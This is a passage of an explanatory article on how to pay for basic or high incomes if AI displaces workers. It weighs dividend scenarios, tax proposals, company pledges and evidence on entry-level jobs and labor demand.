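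RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that AI agents would make the economy about 3.6 times larger by 2045 than AI tools would. If the economy with tools grew by 2% a year, the $60,000 payments would take less than 10% of output in the economy with agents. But a few very large results can pull up the average in a simulation like this. Agents add 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth on average but 2.6 at the median, and at the median rate the same payments would take about 21% of output. RAND also assumes that companies deploy AI successfully, without major transition costs.

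### A million dollars by 2035

The boldest estimate of what AI could pay comes from *AI 2040*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published on July 9. *AI 2040* describes a US–China agreement to slow the race to superintelligence. The plan is mainly a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt it, but it presents the economic effects as predictions of what would follow if they did.

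Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports a "Citizen's Dividend" for American adults that would start at $45,000 in 2032, then reach $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario the dividend comes from, gives different figures of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the dividend is tied to computing capacity and the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation. A million adjusted dollars would therefore buy far less of anything in fixed supply, such as land.

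Governments would limit the number of AI chips and robots and raise most of the money by selling companies permits to run them. If a chip costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $50,000, its owner would pay up to $40,000 for a permit. Governments could therefore collect most of the profit that the limit creates without working out which of a company's profits come from AI.

The first payment is less far-fetched than the later ones. Suppose output grows by 4% a year until 2031 and then by 50% in 2032, the growth rate in the scenario. The $45,000 dividend would then cost about a fifth of national output. Paying $1 million three years later from the same share would require output to nearly triple every year. Even at half of national output, the dividend would require output to double every year. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who wrote the scenario, expect world output to rise about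 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* collects the main criticisms. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI would spread through the economy fast enough for 50% growth in 2032, or that permit fees alone could pay for a much larger welfare state. Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models, and his co-authors found that the returns from using AI in research were still too low, though rising, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They also note that automating AI research would not necessarily transform the whole economy. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that if companies kept adding chips while the rules held back their software, and the agreement then collapsed, AI capabilities could jump very suddenly.

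Krier's doubt about the speed of adoption is the most damaging to the dividend. Mathematicians can use a new model the day it comes out, but a hospital or a building site needs new equipment, permits and procedures, and many of the gains would have to come from such places. If growth were 15% a year from 2032 instead, output in 2035 would be about $68 trillion, and a fifth of it would pay each adult about $51,000. That would still be a very high basic income by today's standards, and overestimating growth in this way would be much easier to cope with than underestimating it.

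### Who bears the cost

**Creating money** puts the cost on people who hold dollars, such as the saver in the earlier example who lost about $2,600 in purchasing power. Owners of shares and property lose much less, because company revenues and house prices usually rise with other prices over time. Musk would lose relatively little because his fortune is mostly in shares. Even if output grew fast enough to keep prices flat, savers would miss out on the lower prices that growth would otherwise have brought.

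Santens, in *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption*, estimates that a 10% value-added tax on most of what people buy would raise $1.76 trillion a year. He would use it to pay every citizen and green card holder more than $450 a month, or about $5,400 a year. People who spent less than about $54,000 a year on taxed goods would gain money overall, and those who spent more would lose money. The tax would raise far more than Amodei's token tax because his applies to only one industry.

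An article in The Jerusalem Post proposes raising taxes on products as AI makes them cheaper and using the money to support people on low incomes. If AI cut the price of a product from $100 to $80, the government would add $20 in tax, and shoppers would still pay $100. The article calls this "imperceptible", but shoppers would lose a $20 saving. The government would also set aside 75% of any corporate and capital gains tax revenue above the level expected without AI. This would not change tax rates, but someone would have to estimate that level.

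Taxes on owners may also reduce innovation. Reason (2026) cites Cato Institute research that associates higher corporate tax rates with less spending on research and fewer patents. This association does not prove that the taxes were the cause, but if they were, some of the burden would fall on workers and consumers through slower growth.

**Voluntary share gifts** come at the expense of existing shareholders, including founders, employees and, once a company is listed, anybody who owns it through a retirement fund. Shareholders who approve a gift have at least agreed to the cost, while taxpayers and savers have not always agreed to theirs. However, the public gets only what the company chooses to give. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits. Valenti writes in *The intelligence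 dividend* that it has gone mostly unused for five years.

### Would the billionaires pay?

Jesse Rothstein, the co-author of the 2019 estimate and a former chief economist at the Labor Department, thinks the only way to fund a basic income is to "massively tax those enormously rich people" who own the machines. He told The Washington Post that it was "a nice surprise" to hear Musk advocating that. Musk had not advocated such a tax, so Rothstein was presumably being ironic. Scott Santens, who proposed the consumption tax and has campaigned for basic income for years, called Musk's post "a marketing tactic" meant to calm people whose jobs are at risk. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* reproduces both men's remarks.

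In *Musk's 'universal high income' serves tech oligarchs more than workers*, the entrepreneur Hamilton (2026) objects to the checks themselves. He doubts that AI will displace workers faster than industrialization did, and he thinks payouts would weaken people's initiative. He also argues that government checks would reduce resistance to automation and so benefit the companies selling it. He tells anyone whose product takes jobs away to "pay people from your own pocket, not my pocket".

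Hamilton's principle is attractive, but Musk doesn't have enough money to fund a high income for everyone. His 4.8 billion SpaceX shares were worth about $700 billion at October's price. If he gave them all away, and selling them did not lower the price, each adult would get a single payment of about $2,600. A high income would require a tax on owners in general every year. Hamilton's argument works better as a test of the proposers' sincerity, and they differ on that test.

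- **Musk** accepts "trillions in tax" in principle but has endorsed no particular tax. His promised gift of SpaceX shares to children is worth about $31 per American, once.
- **Altman and OpenAI** have discussed giving up 1% to 5% of the company, and Altman has refused 50%. The company has committed $1 million in cash to research grants, less than a third of a cent per American.
- **Amodei and Anthropic** committed $350 million in June, about a dollar per American, and then announced the 5% share fund. Amodei is also the only one of the three to have named a rate for a tax specifically on AI use.

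Windfall Trust asked whether Anthropic's June framework was a credible commitment or "cheap talk", and suggested that sharing equity around a stock market listing would help show which. Anthropic announced its fund a few months later, just before it went public. The announcement is evidence that the commitment was credible, though displaced workers have no claim on the fund.

The industry's political spending suggests the opposite. In April, when Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend" to fund direct payments, job training and oversight of AI, industry-funded groups were increasing their spending against his campaign for Congress, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen* presents such groups, which the labs' investors helped to build, as opponents of sharing AI wealth. But Bores's AI safety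 law is enough to explain their hostility. A bill that set a tax rate would be a better test. If the companies supported one that cost them serious money, Santens's word for their support would no longer fit, and if they lobbied against every version, Rothstein's sarcasm would be more than justified.

### People in other countries

Nearly all of these plans would pay only people in the US. Senator Sanders argues that everyone should share in AI's profits because companies built their models on collective human knowledge. People all over the world wrote that material, so the argument also applies to a teacher in Nigeria, who would get nothing from his fund. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend and notes that most policy discussion is about national remedies.

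Altman's token example is an exception, since he divided the tokens among 8 billion people. The AI Futures Project also includes foreigners but gives them much less. In its scenario, about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China get an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035, when an American would get a hundred times as much. A commenter on the forum post *Job less utopia* says the only purpose of the gap is to make the scenario plausible. Alexander calls sharing the wealth with other countries "a nice gesture", because most of them could do little to affect the outcome.

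The gap between rich and poor countries could grow even without a dividend. The White House's January paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), discusses whether AI could separate them as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes the administration's efforts to secure American dominance. If AI companies based in the United States replace call center workers in the Philippines, those workers lose their wages and most of the new profit is taxable in the United States.

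If the Sanders fund's $350 billion a year were shared equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get only about $44 a year. But the fund would not have to pay everyone equally. A speaker in *Why UBI won't save us from AI* says that 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and cites estimates that lifting them all out of it would cost less than $300 billion.

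## Whether job losses call for permanent income support

Paying every adult $12,000 would cost about $3.2 trillion, and a permanent program would cost at least that much every year. If most people who lose work to AI find comparable jobs within a year or two, the government would keep paying them long after they had returned to work. If most never find another job, retraining would prepare them for jobs that do not exist, and wage insurance would pay them nothing.

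In its June framework, Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from an "enduring restructuring", in which demand for human labor stays much lower. It would withdraw support as the labor market recovered from a shock, but expects a restructuring to need more permanent help. Musk offered checks for "unemployment caused by AI" without saying how long he expects the unemployment to last. The plans for shared ownership depend less on how long unemployment lasts, because income can shift from workers to owners even while nearly everyone has a job.

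### Three outcomes for one worker

Suppose the claims processor is out of work for six months and then finds another job at $70,000. She has a one-time loss of $35,000 in pay. Unemployment insurance would replace part of it, and a training course might help her get the new job.

She might instead take the job at $50,000 and stay in it until she retires at 67. She would lose $20,000 a year for 17 years, or $340,000. Wage insurance that paid $10,000 a year for two years would make up only $20,000 of that. A lasting fall in pay can therefore justify permanent support, such as a wage subsidy or income from a fund, even when unemployment is low.

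Demand for labor may instead fall permanently, so that neither she nor a 20-year-old can find work that pays a living wage. Training would then mostly change who got the remaining jobs, and much of the population would need a permanent income that doesn't come from work.

### Low unemployment and a shrinking labor force

The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in early June, shortly before Anthropic published its framework. It was 4.1% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 4.0% in November, a percentage point below the level at which Anthropic's plan begins.

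November's 4% unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. If they had all stayed and looked for work, the rate would have been about 0.1 percentage points higher, enough to cancel the month's fall. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, but counting all of those people as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6%, and some of them probably retired.

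Dean Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, points out in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that net immigration is close to zero, so the United States needs fewer new jobs than it used to. He says that by most estimates, the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

Pay is a little more worrying. Hourly wages rose 3% in a year while prices rose about 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. This might be an early sign of a shift toward worse-paid work, but higher gas prices and tariffs would have the same effect.

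### Fewer starting jobs for young people

National averages can hide what is happening to people early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could take over or speed up. They then compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

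Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of young workers has fallen by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, but nearly half of this shortfall comes from growth in the other occupations. The shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

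The study's main weakness is that the size of the effect may be specific to the firms in its sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, so hiring in those industries has probably weakened across the country. It would still be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to all young workers.

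It is also hard to show that AI is the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But AI may also be best at the textbook knowledge graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

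The occupations most exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was a return to normal. But by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they kept falling for more than three years. Lambert and Schindler found in online professional profiles and job postings that remote work explains much of the pattern, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the payroll records. They also found the steepest declines in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and no such pattern where people mainly use it as an aid. We would expect this difference if AI caused at least part of the decline.

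Employers reduced their headcount by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. But most of the proposed relief is for people who have already had a job. Wage insurance cannot help a 23-year-old who has no previous salary to compare with a new one, and tax credits for retaining staff may even favor current employees. Anthropic would give monthly relief to people who cannot find a first job, but only if unemployment reached about 10%.

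Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. So young people had other jobs to take, although a graduate trained as a programmer may have had to accept lower pay.

### Evidence that the effect is small

In March, Anthropic's own economists found less effect on jobs in *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by combining estimates of what language models can do with records of what people use Claude for, then compared workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with workers in occupations with no measured exposure. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected a chart three days after publication because it had reversed the two groups' labels, so early copies show the wrong group starting fewer jobs.

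Massenkoff and McCrory found no effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found a 14% relative decline in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations, but they call it barely statistically significant. Some of those young people may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen another field, and survey answers about job changes contain errors. The unemployment finding is only partly reassuring, because the government classifies unemployed people by their last job and new graduates may never have had one.

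*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2025 studies that raise further doubts. In Danish data, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not correlated with whether an employer had adopted generative AI. This is a serious objection to blaming AI, although comparing employers can miss some of the harm, because a company that expects to buy AI next year may stop hiring now and still count as a non-adopter. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale found that the mix of more and less exposed occupations in the US had stayed broadly stable. However, a change among 22- to 25-year-olds would barely affect such a broad measure, since they are less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample.

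On this evidence, some white-collar careers have fewer entry-level jobs, possibly because of AI, but demand for labor has not fallen overall. A permanent income for everyone would be a response to widespread job losses that have not happened yet.

### The argument that new work will appear

Some critics think job losses will never call for permanent income support. Reason argues that machines have taken over tasks for about 300 years, and that the total number of jobs has kept rising even as farms and factories employed fewer people. Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that people who predict mass joblessness suffer from "a failure of imagination" (Slashdot reproduces the passage). He argues that they conclude there will be no future jobs because they cannot picture any.

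Richards is right that nobody can list the jobs of 2050, just as nobody in 1950 could have described a web designer's job. But this does not show that new jobs will exist, or that employers will want people to do them.

Reason's more specific example is translation, which AI has done well for years. The journalist Timothy Lee found in 2023 that prices had fallen and customers were buying more translation. Some translators specialized in legal and medical texts that still needed human oversight, some used AI to work faster, and others left the industry. His findings describe well how an occupation adapts to AI that can do part of the work, but since then AI has become much better at the parts that translators still did.

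### Amodei and the Jevons paradox

Amodei made a version of the new-work argument on May 5, at an Anthropic event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He referred to the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines became more efficient, total coal consumption rose, because cheaper steam power made more uses worthwhile. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheaper, more people may hire lawyers, and the country may need more lawyers even though each one handles more cases.

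Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presents this as a change from Amodei's earlier prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei had already made the same point in his October 2024 essay, so the change is smaller than it looks.

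For the paradox to save every job, demand has to grow as fast as productivity. If AI does 90% of the work on an insurance claim, one person can handle ten times as many claims, so an insurer needs ten times as many claims to keep all its processors busy. Cheaper processing will not cause drivers to have ten times as many accidents. Lawyers have better prospects, because many people who could use a lawyer cannot afford one today. At 99% automation, demand would have to grow a hundredfold, and at 100%, no increase in demand would save the job.

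Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption" before the economy adjusts. He also said companies can choose to do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources. Both he and Dimon supported some form of wage assistance and government-funded retraining.

Dimon's model was the federal aid for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade after NAFTA, the 1994 North American trade agreement, but he conceded that it had not worked because the benefits were too hard to get. Karger and colleagues cite research on workers who did get wage insurance through the trade program, which shortened their unemployment by almost four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000. Those workers had plenty of other jobs available, however, so the result supports wage insurance for a temporary shock but is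 weak evidence that it would help in a lasting one.

### If AI can do the new jobs too

New jobs help displaced workers only if machines cannot do those jobs too. If AI and robots can learn almost any task, they can also learn the new tasks that economic growth creates, possibly before a displaced worker finishes retraining. Anthropic warns that if AI can replace people in most kinds of work, governments may not be able to bring back full employment by retraining workers, matching them to openings and helping them move.

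Reason replies that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. The idea comes from trade theory. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by paying him to type, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating room.

Comparative advantage gives people something useful to do, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. If an AI system can process a claim for $2 and a person needs an hour to do it, no insurer will pay the person more than $2 an hour. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so that person would probably have no job. The secretary keeps his job because the surgeon's time is limited, but AI companies can build more data centers. As computing gets cheaper, the most an employer would pay a person for the same task also falls.

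Reason's stronger reply is that people value human contact and may keep paying for it. A patient may want a human nurse even if a robot is just as competent. This demand could support many jobs, especially if the owners of AI companies spend their gains on such services. Nobody knows whether it would be enough to employ most of the workforce, or how well the jobs would pay.

### What economists prefer

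Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results as a working paper in March 2026. Participants made forecasts for three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days.
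- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. AI has advanced quickly since then, so many of them might give a higher figure today.

The table shows how many respondents would adopt four of the six policies in the survey with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Public |
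|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support of up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former salary for up to 18 months, plus wage insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% value-added tax | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

The economists surveyed clearly prefer targeted help, but they are split on basic income: 38.2% oppose it, a similar share support it, and the rest are unsure. The sample was small, with 69 economists, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that includes Nobel laureates.

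A bigger problem with using these answers to judge Musk or Amodei is that Karger and colleagues did not ask which policies people would support in each scenario. An economist who opposes basic income at 4% unemployment might support it if AI could do most jobs. Some respondents wrote that basic income would become inevitable under rapid progress, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with automation in that scenario. The survey also did not ask about a high income.

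If AI progress is rapid, the median economist forecasts unemployment of only 6% in 2050, but a fall in labor force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) from about 62% to 55%. AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs. Most of the people affected would not count as unemployed, so Anthropic's proposed relief, which would begin at 10% unemployment, might never start.

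### Whether payments would discourage work

Reason also argues that large payments would help cause the joblessness they are meant to relieve. Changing occupations is hard, and people who receive generous payments might stay home when they could have found another job.

The evidence supports a milder version of this claim. Recipients of $1,000 a month in the OpenResearch study worked one to two fewer hours a week, and economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected a basic income of the same size to lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, puts that at about 5.5 million people. A payment of $5,000 a month would probably lead many more people to quit, which would be a problem while employers still needed them.

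The incentive to work depends on when a payment ends as well as on its size. If the claims processor receives $600 a week in unemployment benefits and loses them when she takes a job at $35,000, she gains only $3,800 a year by working. A universal payment of the same size would continue, so she would gain the whole $35,000 before tax. Targeted relief can therefore discourage work more than a universal payment does, although a universal payment needs much higher taxes, which also discourage work. Wage insurance avoids most of the problem because people receive it only after they take a job.

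Reason's objection that the payments would discourage people from taking jobs is strongest when job losses are temporary and new jobs are available. It is much weaker if demand for labor has fallen permanently, because there are then few jobs to take.

### Telling the outcomes apart

No single statistic can show which outcome is happening, but several together could.

| Indicator | New jobs at similar pay | Work at lower pay | Lasting fall in demand for labor |
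|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Rises, then recovers | Stays near normal | Stays high, or falls as people give up looking |
| Share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job | Recovers | Changes little | Keeps falling, even in good years |
| Time out of work | Months | Months | Often years |
| Pay in the next job | Close to the old salary | Much lower for years | Few people find a next job |
| Job vacancies | Grow in new occupations | Plentiful, but mostly low-paid | Scarce while output grows |

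Employment among 25- to 54-year-olds is a more useful measure here than overall labor force participation, which was 61.8% in November and falls as the population ages. Output matters because jobs also disappear in ordinary recessions. If employment falls while output keeps growing quickly, automation is a more likely cause than weak demand. Labor's share of income would probably fall in both of the worse outcomes, so a decline would not show which one was happening.

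The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) publishes a monthly dashboard that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. In the ADP firms, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. If that employment began to fall and dismissals rose, it would be an important warning that experienced workers were losing established careers, in addition to young people missing out on first jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California that layoffs are already higher among exposed college-educated workers.

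Even if job losses were clear, no one would know right away whether they were permanent. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment took about six years to fall from its 10% peak to 5%, and most of the jobs came back in some form. A government might need just as long to learn whether AI had permanently reduced the demand for labor, but the claims processor's unemployment insurance would run out after 26 weeks. Benefits that last as long as work is scarce would support her in the meantime, without committing the country to permanent payments for everyone.
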